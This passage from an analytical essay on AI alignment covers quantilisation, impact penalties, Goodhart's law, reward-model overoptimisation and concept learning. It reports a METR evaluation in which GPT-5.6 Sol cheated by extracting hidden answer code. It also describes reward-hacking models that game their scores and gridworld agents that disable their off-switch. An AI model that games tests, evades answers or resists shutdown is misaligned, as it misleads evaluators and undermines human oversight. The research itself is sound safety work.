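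Σ *Q*(*a*) *h*(*a*) ≤ (1/*q*) Σ *D*(*a*) *h*(*a*).

Expected harm is therefore at most 1/*q* times that of the trusted distribution, or 10 times when *q* = 0.1 and 100 times when *q* = 0.01. *Explained simply quantilizers* describes Taylor's second theorem as the important one. Roughly, it shows that someone who knows only that the trusted distribution's expected loss is limited can't do better than quantilise.

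The bound holds for any kind of harm, including harms that people would find hard to judge. For example, *h* could be 1 if a plan produces a patient whom informed people can't classify, and 0 otherwise. Suppose that one in a million of the doctors' plans would do this. A quantiliser with *q* = 0.01 would then choose such a plan with a probability of at most 1 in 10,000, and nobody would have to decide whether the patient was healthy. But if one plan in 50 would do it, the bound is 100 × 1/50 = 2, which tells us nothing because a probability can't exceed 1.

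In *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, Carey (2019) works out when the guarantee is useful. Carey treats true performance as the score the system sees plus a hidden part. If the hidden part is never positive, a quantiliser's expected performance is at least its average score minus *k*/*q*, where *k* is the average hidden loss of the trusted actions.

Suppose the doctors' plans score 50 on average and the top 1% score 90. If *k* = 0.1, a quantiliser with *q* = 0.01 achieves at least 90 − 10 = 80, while copying the doctors guarantees 50 − 0.1 = 49.9. If *k* = 1, the quantiliser's guarantee falls to 90 − 100 = −10, and copying the doctors is safer. So the bound is useful when ordinary actions rarely do serious harm and the best of them score much higher than the average.

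The guarantee weakens if the score also leaves out benefits. Hidden benefits in some of the doctors' plans could then cancel hidden harms in others, and the top 1% might contain mostly the harmful ones. Carey shows that if hidden benefits and harms both have no limit, only copying the trusted distribution has any guarantee.

Repeated choices cause trouble too. Suppose a harmful plan takes three unusual steps, and doctors take each one independently once in 1,000 times, so they take all three once in a billion. A system that quantilised each step separately could take each step 100 times as often, and so take all three once in 1,000, which is a million times as often as doctors do. Quantilising whole plans would limit the increase to a factor of 100, but the system would have to commit to a plan in advance.

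Carey also tested quantilisation in three simulated tasks with flawed scores, using recordings of human players as the trusted distribution. In a pinball game, for example, a program can score indefinitely by trapping the ball between two bumpers. An agent trained to maximise the score exploited it in all three tasks, and the quantilisers did better than that agent by the true measure. However, a quantiliser clearly beat plain imitation only in a task involving a hopping robot. The quantilisers did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two tasks, including the pinball game, which was the only task that met the conditions for the guarantee.

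These quantilisers could only approximate the human distribution. One participant in a discussion on the website of Forethought, a research organisation, said that how to train a quantiliser is an open problem. *Explained simply quantilizers* suggests a simpler version, which samples *N* actions and takes the best. With *N* = 100, this version also makes no action more than 100 times as likely as it is in the distribution being sampled, because an action can't be chosen unless it is among the 100 samples.

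The limit also applies to good surprises. If one in a billion of the doctors' plans contained a cure for dementia, a quantiliser with *q* = 0.01 would choose it at most one time in ten million. This is a serious drawback, since much of the appeal of very capable systems is that they might find cures no doctor would think of.

### Charging for changes in what the agent can achieve

Impact penalties allow unusual actions but discourage large effects. In *attainable utility preservation*, which Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, introduced, the designers give an agent a main reward *R*, which may be wrong, and a set of auxiliary goals, which may be random. Let *Qᵢ*(*s*, *a*) be the best total the agent could expect on auxiliary goal *i* if it took action *a* in situation *s* and pursued that goal from then on. (This *Q* has nothing to do with the quantiliser's.)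 Let ∅ stand for doing nothing. The agent then maximises

*R*(*s*, *a*) − λ × Σ |*Qᵢ*(*s*, *a*) − *Qᵢ*(*s*, ∅)| / Σ *Qᵢ*(*s*, ∅).

The agent gets its ordinary reward minus a penalty for changing how well it could achieve the other goals, compared with doing nothing. The division turns the change into a proportion, and λ sets the size of the penalty.

Suppose a factory robot could score 10, 10 and 20 on three auxiliary goals if it did nothing. Carrying a box the long way round earns a reward of 1 and changes those scores to 10, 9 and 20, a total change of 1 out of 40. A short cut that wrecks a machine earns 1.2 and changes them to 4, 10 and 2, a change of 24 out of 40. Subtracting λ = 0.67 times each fraction from the reward leaves about 0.98 for the long way and 0.80 for the short cut. The robot therefore takes the long way and leaves the machine intact, even though nobody told it that the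 machine mattered.

The formula penalises gains in ability as well as losses. If it penalised only losses, an agent about to be switched off could disable the switch without penalty, because staying on would let it achieve more.

Turner and colleagues tested the method in five small grid worlds, with random auxiliary goals. An ordinary agent pushed a crate irretrievably into a corner, bumped into a person and disabled its off-switch. An agent with the penalty avoided all three and passed the other two tests. One version behaved this way with as few as five random goals. These results are impressive because the agent had no definition of a side effect. But it could only move in four directions or stand still, so they are weak evidence about a system that can redesign lungs.

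The results also depended heavily on design details. A variant that penalised only losses disabled the off-switch. So did a variant that looked only one step ahead, because most of the effect of disabling it came later. With λ above 1, the agent never finished its task, because reaching the goal ended the game and left it unable to achieve anything else.

*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) replaces the auxiliary goals with arbitrary scoring functions and adjusts λ while the system runs, with a guaranteed limit on how often undesirable outcomes occur in the long run. Designers no longer have to guess λ, but they do have to specify which outcomes are undesirable, and nobody can do that in the case of the stroke patient.

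### Motives that reject actions

Carlsmith would change what the system cares about as well as what it can do. He agrees with Yudkowsky that value is fragile when an AI optimises very hard for long-term outcomes, but he doesn't think anyone needs to build an AI whose values are safe to optimise that hard. He thinks developers should instead aim for AIs that follow instructions and reject what he calls rogue behaviour, such as resisting shutdown or taking over the world.

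The motives he has in mind apply to actions. An honest person asks whether what she is about to say is a lie. She isn't trying to minimise the number of lies in the world, and she would refuse to lie now even if this meant telling five lies later. In the same way, the AI would check whether an action follows its instructions, and would obey them even if it expected to be shut down as a result.

Carlsmith argues that such a motive needn't match the human concept in every case. He imagines one AI that cares about honesty and another that cares about "schmonesty", which agrees with honesty throughout training but differs from it in some other cases. The second AI can be just as safe if the two concepts also agree in the dangerous situations it meets. Two honest people may likewise disagree about what counts as honest in far-fetched cases, but that is no reason to expect either of them to cheat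 us.

He compares recognising a cat in an unusual photograph with producing the most catlike image possible. He suspects that the second task requires a much more accurate concept, because it searches for whatever the concept scores highest. Rejecting rogue actions is more like the first. He adds that even if an AI did look for the most "schmonest" action available, the result might be strange without being an attempt to seize power.

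Carlsmith recognises several difficulties:

- An AI that won't lie may find a way to take power without technically lying. AI researchers call this the *nearest unblocked neighbour* problem.
- A rule with too little weight gives way when the stakes are high. A rule with infinite weight could leave the AI obsessed with the tiny chance that something it says counts as a lie.
- If the AI adopts a new model of the world, its concept of lying may no longer apply as it did before. This is de Blanc's ontological crisis again, in a rule instead of a goal.

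He hopes to reduce these problems by also limiting the AI's options, so that its motives have to work only in the situations it will face and at its actual level of ability.

An AI that follows instructions still faces the problem with "health", because it has been told to restore the patient to health. If the concept doesn't determine whether new brain tissue would do that, it is also undetermined whether growing the tissue would obey the instruction. But an AI that found the instruction unclear could stop and say so.

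### Armstrong's reply

In *Value generalisation theory of change* (August 2026), Armstrong answers that alignment doesn't split into simpler parts like these. He has spent years looking for such parts, working on low-impact AIs, AIs that only answer questions from inside a secure "box", and AIs that are indifferent to being switched off. He says all of them "kind of work", but only by being very limited.

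An indifferent AI, for example, won't try to stop people from switching it off, but it won't help them either. It might melt down the off-button for its metal. A better AI would respect the purpose of the button, keep its sub-agents under human control and avoid irreversible damage. To do this, it would have to extend a concept, by judging what the button's purpose requires in situations its designers never considered.

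Armstrong's main example is the rule that an AI should rely on *informed, uncoerced* human feedback. Pointing a gun at someone's head is clearly coercion, but people already live under social, economic and emotional pressure, which an AI could exploit. As his cases of the insects and the dying child show, somebody also has to judge which details matter and when pressure is welcome. The AI also should not take over the world to get the best-informed and least-pressured answers possible. The rule therefore depends on many values besides honest communication. He thinks the phrase is meaningful but impossible to define formally.

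He and Gorman make a similar point about attainable utility preservation, which is meant to limit an agent's power and side effects. They agree that it does so in typical situations. In more extreme ones, the formal measure no longer matches the ordinary concept of power. Tests in typical situations, like the grid worlds, can't rule this out.

The reply is convincing about "low impact" and "uncoerced", which are everyday concepts and could fail like any others. It is weaker against quantilisation, whose bound uses neither concept. People still need everyday concepts to decide whose actions to trust and how much harm those actions do, but they can judge these things for ordinary doctors in ordinary hospitals.

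Armstrong grants that, in theory, some method might need only part of the ability to extend values. He would count such a method as solving the whole problem, because in his view solving alignment means solving value generalisation. Carlsmith sets a lower standard, requiring only that AIs safely follow instructions in the situations they encounter. An AI could meet that standard without a view on what a good life would be for a digital copy of a person. They therefore disagree partly about how much an aligned AI has to be able to do.

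### Does a limit need the same precision as a target?

The rest of the case depends on whether Carlsmith is right that a concept can be less exact when a system uses it to reject actions. Suppose a system has a million equally likely plans, of which 1,000 are harmful. Using its concept of harm, it rejects 99% of the harmful plans and none of the harmless ones. Ten harmful plans then remain, along with 999,000 harmless ones.

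| How the system chooses among the remaining plans | Chance of a harmful plan |
|---|---|
| At random | about 1 in 100,000 |
| Quantilisation with *q* = 0.01 | at most about 1 in 1,000 |
| Highest score, if harmful plans score highest | certain |

The concept is equally accurate in all three rows. If the system searches hard for the highest score, the limit has to catch every one of the 1,000 harmful plans, so it needs to be about as exact as a target would. A much rougher limit is enough if the system searches weakly. Carlsmith's argument therefore works best when combined with something like quantilisation or strict control of the system's options.

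Unlike a target, a limit can treat "unclear" as "no". A system with the goal of making patients healthy has to give the stroke patient some score. A system that instead rejects any treatment whose result informed people couldn't classify doesn't have to score her, and her family never faces the question. The system still has to recognise that the case is unclear, but this is easier than settling it.

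This caution can do harm. Under the same rule, a system in 1950 that foresaw patients with a heartbeat but no working brain might have rejected the mechanical ventilator, which has since kept many people alive until they recovered. If the new tissue is the stroke patient's only chance of speaking again, refusing it is also a serious decision about her life. People could let the system make exceptions, but they would then have to decide which unclear results were worth having.

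Familiar conditions may also change. As Carlsmith notes, the presence of powerful AI could by itself make the world very different from the one a system was trained in, though continued training might help the system keep up. If other companies' machines had already rebuilt half the population, doctors' old plans would no longer be a safe guide, and even a cautious system would have patients whom nobody knew how to classify.

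## Does pushing a measure to its maximum lead to the cases where it fails?

Most people in this debate accept that a strong optimiser could separate features that normally occur together, but they disagree about whether it would have a reason to. On the bleak view, the highest scores lie where a measure fails, so any system that searches hard enough will end up there. The cautious school expects this only when the system searches very hard. People who think that machines can learn human concepts well may hope that a good measure stays good at the top of its range. Researchers have settled part of this question with mathematics and a little more with experiments on language models.

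### Four variants of Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law covers several mechanisms. According to MIRI, Scott Garrabrant proposed a list of four, which Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, then worked out in more detail. *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) summarises the four, and each has an easy example in medicine:

- **Regressional:** The measure differs somewhat from the goal, for example because it is noisy, so choosing the highest score also selects for the difference. A hospital that tests fifty drugs and adopts the one with the best trial result will usually find that it works less well on later patients.
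- **Extremal:** The measure and the goal are related differently at the extremes. A low resting heart rate is a sign of fitness in most people, but a rate of 25 beats a minute usually means that something is wrong with the heart.
- **Causal:** The measure and the goal are correlated, but changing the measure doesn't change the goal. Patients who go home early are healthier on average because doctors discharge people who have recovered. Sending everyone home on the second day wouldn't cure them.
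- **Adversarial:** Someone with different aims games the measure. A hospital ranked by its death rate could turn away the sickest patients.

In all four examples, people can still judge how healthy the patients are, so only the measure has failed. The extremal variant is the most likely to involve a failure of the concept too. *Embedded Agency* (2019) relates the difference between the regressional and extremal variants to that between interpolation and extrapolation. Regressional errors occur within the range where the correlation holds, while extremal errors occur when optimisation goes beyond it. An optimiser that leaves the range where a measure works may also leave the range where people learned the concept. A heart rate of 25 is outside the first range but inside the second, since any cardiologist can interpret it, while the stroke patient with new brain tissue is outside both.

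The other three variants can occur in familiar cases. A manipulated death rate or a drug trial that succeeded by chance can mislead a hospital even when all its patients are ordinary.

### When the error is well behaved

In the simplest case of the regressional variant, each option has a true value *V* and a score *U* = *V* + *X*, where *X* is an error unrelated to *V*. Suppose *V* and *X* both follow the standard normal distribution, the bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The highest score among a million options is then about 6.9 on average.

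Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the formula for how much of such a score is real. With both means at 0, the expected true value of an option that scores *u* is

*u* × Var(*V*) / (Var(*V*) + Var(*X*)).

Both variances are 1, so the expected true value is half the score, or about 3.4, and the other half is error. This is because two fairly rare events together are much more likely than one extremely rare event. A score of 6.9 is about 150,000 times as likely to come from 3.45 points of value and 3.45 points of error as from error alone.

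Searching more options still raises the expected true value of the one we choose, from about 1.1 for the best of ten to 2.3 for the best of a thousand and 3.4 for the best of a million. The best of a million scores 6.9, however, so anyone who takes the score as the true value will be disappointed. *Embedded Agency* calls this variant the easiest to beat, because we can use Bayes's theorem to work out how far to discount the score. In this example we halve every score, which leaves the ranking unchanged, so we choose the same option but expect less from it.

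### When rare errors are enormous

The result changes if very large errors are more likely. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studies errors with *heavy tails*, meaning that the chance of an error above *x* shrinks more slowly than any exponential as *x* grows.

For example, suppose the error has the probability density 2/(π(1 + *x*²)²). Its mean is still 0 and its variance is still 1, but an error above 10 now occurs in about one in 5,000 options, compared with about one in 10²³ under the normal distribution. The expected true value no longer rises in proportion to the score.

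| Score on the measure | Expected true value, normal error | Expected true value, heavy-tailed error |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 1.3 |
| 7 | 3.5 | 0.6 |
| 67 | practically never occurs | 0.06 |

With this error, the highest score among a million options is typically about 67, but the expected true value of that option is only 0.06, barely above the average of 0 from choosing at random. An option with a true value of 5 needs an error of 62 to score 67, which is only about a third more likely than the error of 67 needed by an option with a true value of 0. But true values near 5 are about 270,000 times rarer than true values near 0, so nearly all the options that score 67 have an ordinary true value and a very large error.

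Kwa and colleagues prove this more generally for errors that are independent of the true value. If the error has a sufficiently heavier tail than the true value, the expected true value returns to its ordinary average as the required score rises, which they call *catastrophic Goodhart*. If the error's tail thins out fast enough, the expected true value instead rises without limit, provided there is no limit to how good the options can be.

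El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, also find that the outcome depends on the tail of the error. They distinguish a weak form of the law, in which further optimisation is useless for the true goal, from a strong form, in which it is harmful. The table shows limited harm. Pushing the score from 3 to 67 loses nearly everything the search had gained, but the result is still no worse than a random choice, and "catastrophic" is a strong word for that. An independent error can cancel the gains from a search, but an outcome worse than not searching at all would need another explanation.

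Real errors often depend on the true value, and then even light-tailed errors don't guarantee that strong optimisation is safe. Kwa and colleagues give an example that we can read as a medical test. The test is exact for unusually well or unusually ill patients, whose true value lies outside the range from −1 to 1. For everyone else it has a normal error with a standard deviation of 2. The error averages 0 at every true value, so the test looks fair. But almost all the patients with extremely high scores are ordinary people with a large positive error, and their true value can't exceed 1. Kwa and colleagues say that the expected true value tends to 0 as the score rises. It should tend to 1, because patients at the top of the ordinary range need a slightly smaller error to reach the same score. In either case, selecting for higher scores soon stops finding healthier people.

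These results also apply to attempts to keep an AI close to familiar behaviour. Developers often train a language model to score highly on a reward model, which predicts human preferences, while penalising its Kullback-Leibler divergence from the original language model. If the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, keeping this divergence small does not protect against them. Suppose one in a billion ordinary plans scores above a million because of an error in the measure. An AI that chose such a plan once in 10,000 decisions would raise its average score by about 100 or more, while its divergence would be only about 0.001. The penalty is small because the divergence is averaged over all decisions. Quantilisation would prevent this, because it limits how much more often the system can choose any one plan than the original model would.

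Kwa and colleagues tested whether two open reward models have errors like this, partly by scoring 30,000 random strings of text and 16,000 texts written by a language model. One result was ambiguous, but on the whole the scores looked light-tailed. They also searched for the text with the highest score. The text they found was so improbable that using it 1% of the time would have produced a divergence of about 13, and this would have raised the average score by at most about 0.03. This suggests that these reward models don't have enormous errors that are easy to reach, though a stronger search might find some. Kwa and colleagues doubt that the errors are independent of the true value, and note that many real quantities, such as financial returns, have heavy tails.

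### Goals that leave something out

An optimiser can also do damage with a perfectly accurate measure if the measure covers only some of what people care about. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, imagine a world with *L* attributes that people value. They give a robot a goal that includes fewer than *L* of them. More of any attribute is better for people, but resources are limited, so the robot can't raise every attribute indefinitely.

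Their first theorem is that if the robot settles on a final state, every attribute left out of its goal has fallen to the lowest level it can reach. Otherwise, the robot could reduce one of them further, use the freed resources to raise an attribute in its goal, and get a higher score.

They illustrate the model with a service that recommends content and has four attributes: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The true value is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. Suppose the service starts with 1, 5, 6 and 6, for a total of 18. If its goal includes only revenue and engagement, it scores highest by raising both to about 7.1 and letting the other two fall to 0. The total is then about 14.1, less than at the start. The best possible total is 20, with every attribute at 5.

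The loss in this example is modest because the omitted attributes stop at 0. The second theorem shows when the loss can be as large as we like, whichever attributes the goal includes and whatever route the robot takes. It has several assumptions:

- The designers fix the goal once, and the robot keeps optimising until it gets as close as possible to the highest score.
- The possible worlds that meet any given standard form what mathematicians call a compact set. Roughly, if the robot changes the world far enough in any direction, the result becomes either impossible or worse than the standard.
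- At least one omitted attribute can fall far enough.

The second assumption is plausible when people gain less and less from each further unit of an attribute and each unit requires giving up more of the others. The first is easier to avoid. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that the robot does no harm if it leaves every omitted attribute unchanged. They also show that it can improve matters if it wastes no resources and changes the world slowly compared with how fast people react, and if people keep rewriting the goal to mention what they currently care about most. Combining these two approaches leads to the best possible state. These results favour the cautious school, although someone would still have to tell the robot how to leave unchanged the things nobody thought to mention.

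Marklund and colleagues, whose theorem supports limiting what an optimiser can do, call a result catastrophic if its value falls below a threshold. The threshold lies between what an agent achieves by acting without any information and what a very capable agent achieves by maximising an arbitrary score. This definition is useful only if the capable agent does much worse than the uninformed one. That is plausible if the capable agent can rearrange the whole world, but not if it can only choose between licensed drugs.

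Both models also assume that every outcome has a true value. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, people's utility is defined for every possible state, even those the robot could never reach. For the stroke patient, this would mean that there was already a number for how good her new life is. Because of this assumption, neither theorem can show that a concept has stopped being well defined.

### Can a model show that extreme optimisation is fatal?

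A much stronger claim is that pursuing virtually any stated goal to the extreme would wipe out humanity. Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson, in *Extinction Risks from AI*, take no position on whether it is true. They ask what a mathematical model would need in order to test the usual argument for it, which they set out roughly as follows:

1. Any attempt to specify human values will be imperfect, because concepts such as "happiness" and "being alive" are hard to define in terms of fundamental physics.
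2. An imperfect goal gives an agent reasons to disrupt its surroundings, because it can use almost anything as a resource.
3. Disruption taken to the extreme would kill everyone.
4. Restrictions won't stop a sufficiently powerful agent, which could work through other people, copy itself, dismantle the restrictions or do something that nobody foresaw.

We can't use a model that leaves out one of these steps to test whether the argument works. To represent the first step, the model can't include happiness or harm as a basic ingredient. An extreme example of this mistake is giving the agent just two actions, labelled "help" and "harm". The agent must also be able to take apart virtually everything in its environment, and humanity must be able to die out. For the fourth step, the model needs at least one of the ways around a restriction, such as other agents who react flexibly. The characters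 in the video game *The Sims* aren't flexible enough to count.

By this standard, we can't learn much about extinction from Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, since it starts from a ready-made list of everything people value. A richer model would meet more of the conditions, but it must also be simple enough for experts to find the best strategy for each goal and prove it is nearly optimal. Kovarik and colleagues conclude that current scientific methods might not be able to show whether the danger is real.

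That is a good reason to be wary of anyone who claims to have proved or refuted the danger with a simple model. But it isn't evidence that concepts are indeterminate, since people can apply a concept without hesitation even if nobody can define it in physical terms.

### What happens to reward models

Gao and colleagues ran the best-known early experiment on what optimisation does to actual measures. Because human judgements are expensive, they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, which they called the *gold* model, in place of people. They used it to label the better answer in each of 100,000 pairs, then trained smaller proxy models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on most of these labels. Finally, they generated *n* answers to each question, kept the one with the highest proxy score and checked its score from the gold model.

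As *n* grew, the gold score rose at first and later fell. The curve fitted the formula

*R* = *d*(α − β*d*),

where *R* is the gain in the gold score and *d* is the square root of the divergence from the original model, which is ln *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*. The constants α and β depend on the proxy. If α = 1 and β = 0.25, for example, the gain peaks at 1.0 when *n* is about 150, and has fallen to about 0.66 by the time *n* reaches 60,000. The researchers chose the formula using values of *n* up to 1,000, then tested it successfully up to 60,000. Larger proxies did better, as did proxies trained on more data.

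A normally distributed error that is independent of the true value can't produce the fall in true value, because with such an error the true value always rises with the score. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to the extremal variant. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the proxy might keep rewarding length after it stopped helping. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the errors are not independent of the true value, since answers with large errors may also have features that people dislike.

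In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) repeated the experiment with newer models. Their gold model had 70 billion parameters, and their proxies had 0.6 to 4 billion. They trained the proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons, then chose the best of up to 8,192 answers to each of 128 new questions.

The highest gold score they could reach grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. For the smallest proxy, this rule explained 99.2% of the variation, compared with 57.1% for a straight line. The plain logarithm did almost as well, at 99.0%, so the slow growth is more certain than its exact form. If the highest score were proportional to the square root of the logarithm, 500 times as many comparisons would raise it by only about 40%. The rule also held when random noise changed about a third of the labels.

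Aouad and colleagues model the task as choosing among independent normal variables using noisy comparisons, and prove that no method can beat this slow rate of growth in their model. They conclude that developers should allow more optimisation only as the logarithm of the amount of data grows. This result is useful to developers who can limit optimisation, but it weakens the hope that more human feedback will let a very strong optimiser run safely, because the data would have to grow exponentially with the amount of optimisation. Choosing the best of 8,192 answers is also a weak search compared with that of a system that could redesign bodies.

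As a measure is pushed higher, the true value often rises and then falls, but not always. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a proxy that equals the true value plus a constant. Every score is wrong, but the options are still ranked correctly, so choosing the highest score does no harm however many options there are. The same paper describes work by Khalaf and colleagues, who found that the true value can also rise throughout, fall from the start, or fall and then recover. Whether an imperfect measure fails at its maximum depends on which options its errors favour.

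Often the errors favour answers that only look good. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, finds that a high proxy score tends to go with real quality early in training, and that superficial features take over once the model's answers become unlike those on which the proxy was accurate. Two recent examples are quite plain:

- *Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a legal model whose training rewarded surface features of good legal writing. On 84 test cases the score rose but correctness did not. The model wrote at greater length, used more citations and jargon, and avoided committing itself to an answer. The paper proves that such evasion is the best strategy when the score has no penalty for it.
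- *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* cites a 2026 experiment by Wahi, in which a change to a prompt raised a score for the quality of a model's reasons from 23.1% to 80.0%. The model had copied the wording that the score rewarded, and its ability to identify defects was no more precise than before.

Both examples are clear cases of proxy failure, because a lawyer could see that the legal model had not answered the question and an engineer could count the correctly identified defects.

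### How long a task can GPT-5.6 Sol do?

In June 2026 METR, an organisation that tests AI models, evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and got three very different figures for the same ability. METR was estimating the model's *time horizon*, the length of task it completes half the time, where length is how long the task takes a skilled person. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, METR gave the model over 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day.

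METR (2026) reported that the model cheated more often than any other public model it had tested with the same setup. METR defines cheating as exploiting a bug in the test or using a forbidden strategy to score better. On one task, for example, the model extracted hidden source code that showed the expected answer. The estimate depends on how METR scores such attempts.

| How METR scores cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
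|---|---|---|
| As failure (its usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Excluded from the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | over 270 hours | beyond the reliable range of the tasks |

METR doesn't consider any of these figures a robust measurement. Excluding the cheating left no data for several of the most informative long tasks. METR notes that the wording of the tasks and prompts can affect how often a model cheats. Based on other benchmarks and the general trend, METR judged that the model was not far beyond its rivals. OpenAI reviewed the post before publication, though METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

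With earlier models, one number could measure both whether a model can finish a long task properly and whether it can get the test to record a success. For GPT-5.6 Sol, these two abilities differ so much that the single number has lost most of its meaning. A company that wants working software should care about the first ability, while someone worried about security should also care about the second. As with the odd objects in the sorting factory, the answer depends on what people want to know. Copying a hidden answer doesn't show that a model can do the work, and people can see this without rethinking the concept of ability.

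### The missing premise

Optimisation can drive a measure towards its own errors, and it does so more reliably when the errors have heavy tails, when they are related to the true value, or when the goal omits something that competes for resources. This supports the claim that strong optimisers cause proxy failure, but it can't by itself show that they cause indeterminacy, because each of these calculations and experiments has a right answer fixed in advance. The normal example has a true value *V*, and a gold reward model returns a number for any text, including gibberish. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment leaves out the gap between the labels and what people really want.

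The bleak argument needs a further premise to get from proxy failure to indeterminacy, namely that the options that score highest are unusually likely to be ones on which informed people have no settled verdict. This is close to Armstrong's claim that an optimiser will move towards the situations where people have defined their values least well. But many unfamiliar outcomes, such as a universe full of molecular smiley faces, are plainly bad. So the premise could hold for health but not for happiness, or only for measures good enough to exclude the obvious disasters.

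Researchers could adapt the reward-model experiments to test this. They would train a reward model on people's judgements of medical outcomes, generate many unusual outcomes, and select the highest-scoring of 1, 100, 10,000 and 1,000,000. Panels of doctors, patients and relatives would then read a full description of each selected outcome and say whether the patient was healthy, not healthy, or not clearly either. Some weeks later, the same people would judge the same outcomes described in different words. The researchers would also need a comparison set of equally strange outcomes that had not been selected for a high score, so that they could tell whether optimisation caused the doubt or whether people are unsure about anything strange.

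If the panels mostly agreed that the top-scoring patients were ill, the experiment would have found another proxy failure, and if they agreed that the patients were healthy, the measure would have held up. The premise would gain support if doubtful and changing verdicts became more common as the search grew stronger, and more common than in the comparison set. For example, it would be strong evidence if 10% of the outcomes in both sets were unsettled at first, and the figure then rose to 40% in the selected set but stayed at 10% in the comparison set. A stable split between people who were each certain would be weaker evidence.

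A second version of the experiment could give a low score to any outcome that the first panels found unclear. If the selected outcomes were then easy to judge and still good, an optimiser could avoid the gaps in a concept without anyone having to fill them. Both versions would test only outcomes that people can understand from a written description. A relative who reads about a rebuilt patient and calls the patient healthy might change her mind after they have lived together for a year.

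## Do trained models carry human concepts into new situations?

Yudkowsky and Bostrom mostly pictured strong optimisers as machines pursuing a goal that programmers had written down or taught with a few examples. Developers of language models instead start by training a model to predict an enormous amount of human-written text, a stage called *pretraining*, so the model learns to use words like "health" and "honesty" before anyone gives it a task. If it learns the human concepts along with the words, nobody has to define them, and the problem may be much smaller than it looked.

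### The case that the problem has shrunk

*Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (Matthew Barnett, 2023) makes this case using one of Yudkowsky's parables. Your mother is trapped in a burning building, and you wish for her to be further from its centre. The wish-granting machine throws her out of the building. You also cared whether she was hurt, but you didn't mention it. Barnett points out that GPT-4 doesn't make this kind of mistake. It usually does what people mean and gives reasonable answers to ethical questions.

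Barnett thinks that researchers at MIRI used to see two hard problems: specifying a function that scores outcomes about as well as an ordinary person would, and making a machine care about that function. Because of GPT-4, he believes the first is nearly solved. People could describe an outcome to a future model and ask how good it was. They could also inspect its answers, which they couldn't do with a machine that understood human values but lied or stayed silent. Barnett doesn't claim that GPT-4 cares about human values.

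Katja Grace, who studies risks from AI, makes a similar argument about faces. Nobody has written a definition of a human face that would let a program draw one, but networks trained on photographs draw convincing faces without leaving out the nose. Yudkowsky argues that value is fragile, which suggests that a machine's picture of a good life would probably lack something just as important. Grace's example gives some reason to doubt this.

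A reader who replied to Armstrong in 2026 went further, arguing that pretraining copies human psychology into the model, so the model's values extend about as far as people's own. In a situation that no society has faced, the model would become uncertain, as people would. The model might also copy a human weakness. People evolved to want a reputation for cooperating, and some cheat a little when they are sure nobody will find out.

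Carlsmith suggests that learning human concepts early could also affect a model's motives. Natural selection couldn't make people care directly about spreading their genes, because for most of history nobody had that concept. A language model learns the concept of honesty early, so later training could attach a motive to it.

If all this is right, misgeneralisation should become much rarer, but indeterminacy would remain. Barnett's standard is the judgement of an average human, and a model that met it still couldn't settle a case that divides people, such as the stroke patient's. It could at least tell her family that the question was open.

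### What it means to have a concept

People who say a model has a human concept may be making any of four claims. Suppose a model helps run the hospital that pays its wards according to patients' pain scores.

- **Recognition:** The model can tell that patients who go home on heavy doses of opioids haven't recovered, even if their scores are good.
- **Verdict:** When a new kind of treatment produces a new kind of patient, the model gives the answer that informed people would give.
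- **Action:** When the model runs a ward, it treats patients according to that answer, even if this lowers the ward's income.
- **Robustness:** The model's answers stay correct when something searches for the outcomes that it will rate as healthiest.

A model could satisfy some of these without the others, as people can. A doctor who defrauds an insurer knows which of his patients are ill. An auditor may judge ordinary accounts correctly but still approve a set designed to deceive her.

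Barnett's evidence is mostly about recognition and about verdicts in fairly ordinary cases. A year later he restated his main point as a claim about action, that language models usually carry out instructions as the user intended. That was a fair description of chatbots, but it fits GPT-5.6 Sol less well, since that model extracted hidden answers during METR's tests, which its testers didn't intend.

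### Whether the same word means the same concept

Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024) warn in *Concept Alignment* that a shared vocabulary doesn't guarantee shared concepts. Young children think a tall, thin glass holds more juice than a short, wide one, even after watching someone pour the same amount into both. A child and an adult can both ask for "more juice" and understand each other well enough until the glasses have different shapes. They may then be unable to agree on how to divide the juice fairly, even though both want to.

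Language models are less likely to confuse two features as crudely as the chest X-ray classifier did, because their training data contains each word in many sentences about many kinds of situations. The juice example is harder to dismiss. Like Alexander's two people who learned "happy" from the same cases, the child and the adult disagree only when features that normally go together, such as the height and volume of a drink, no longer do.

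An earlier experiment shows how a mistake about concepts can become a mistake about values. *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of Alice, who wants coffee. She prefers a bakery, but she can reach it only by going through a building into a courtyard. The building is unlocked, but she doesn't know that, so she goes to a fast-food restaurant. An observer who assumes she knows will conclude that she prefers fast food.

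The researchers turned this story into simple mazes, in which some blocks had gaps that a walker might not notice. One program used the walkers' movements to infer only which goal they preferred. Another also inferred whether they knew about the gaps. In the hardest scenario, the walker preferred the pink goal but didn't know about the gaps, so she reached it in only one maze out of three. The first program inferred with high confidence that she preferred the yellow goal, while the second correctly inferred that she preferred the pink one.

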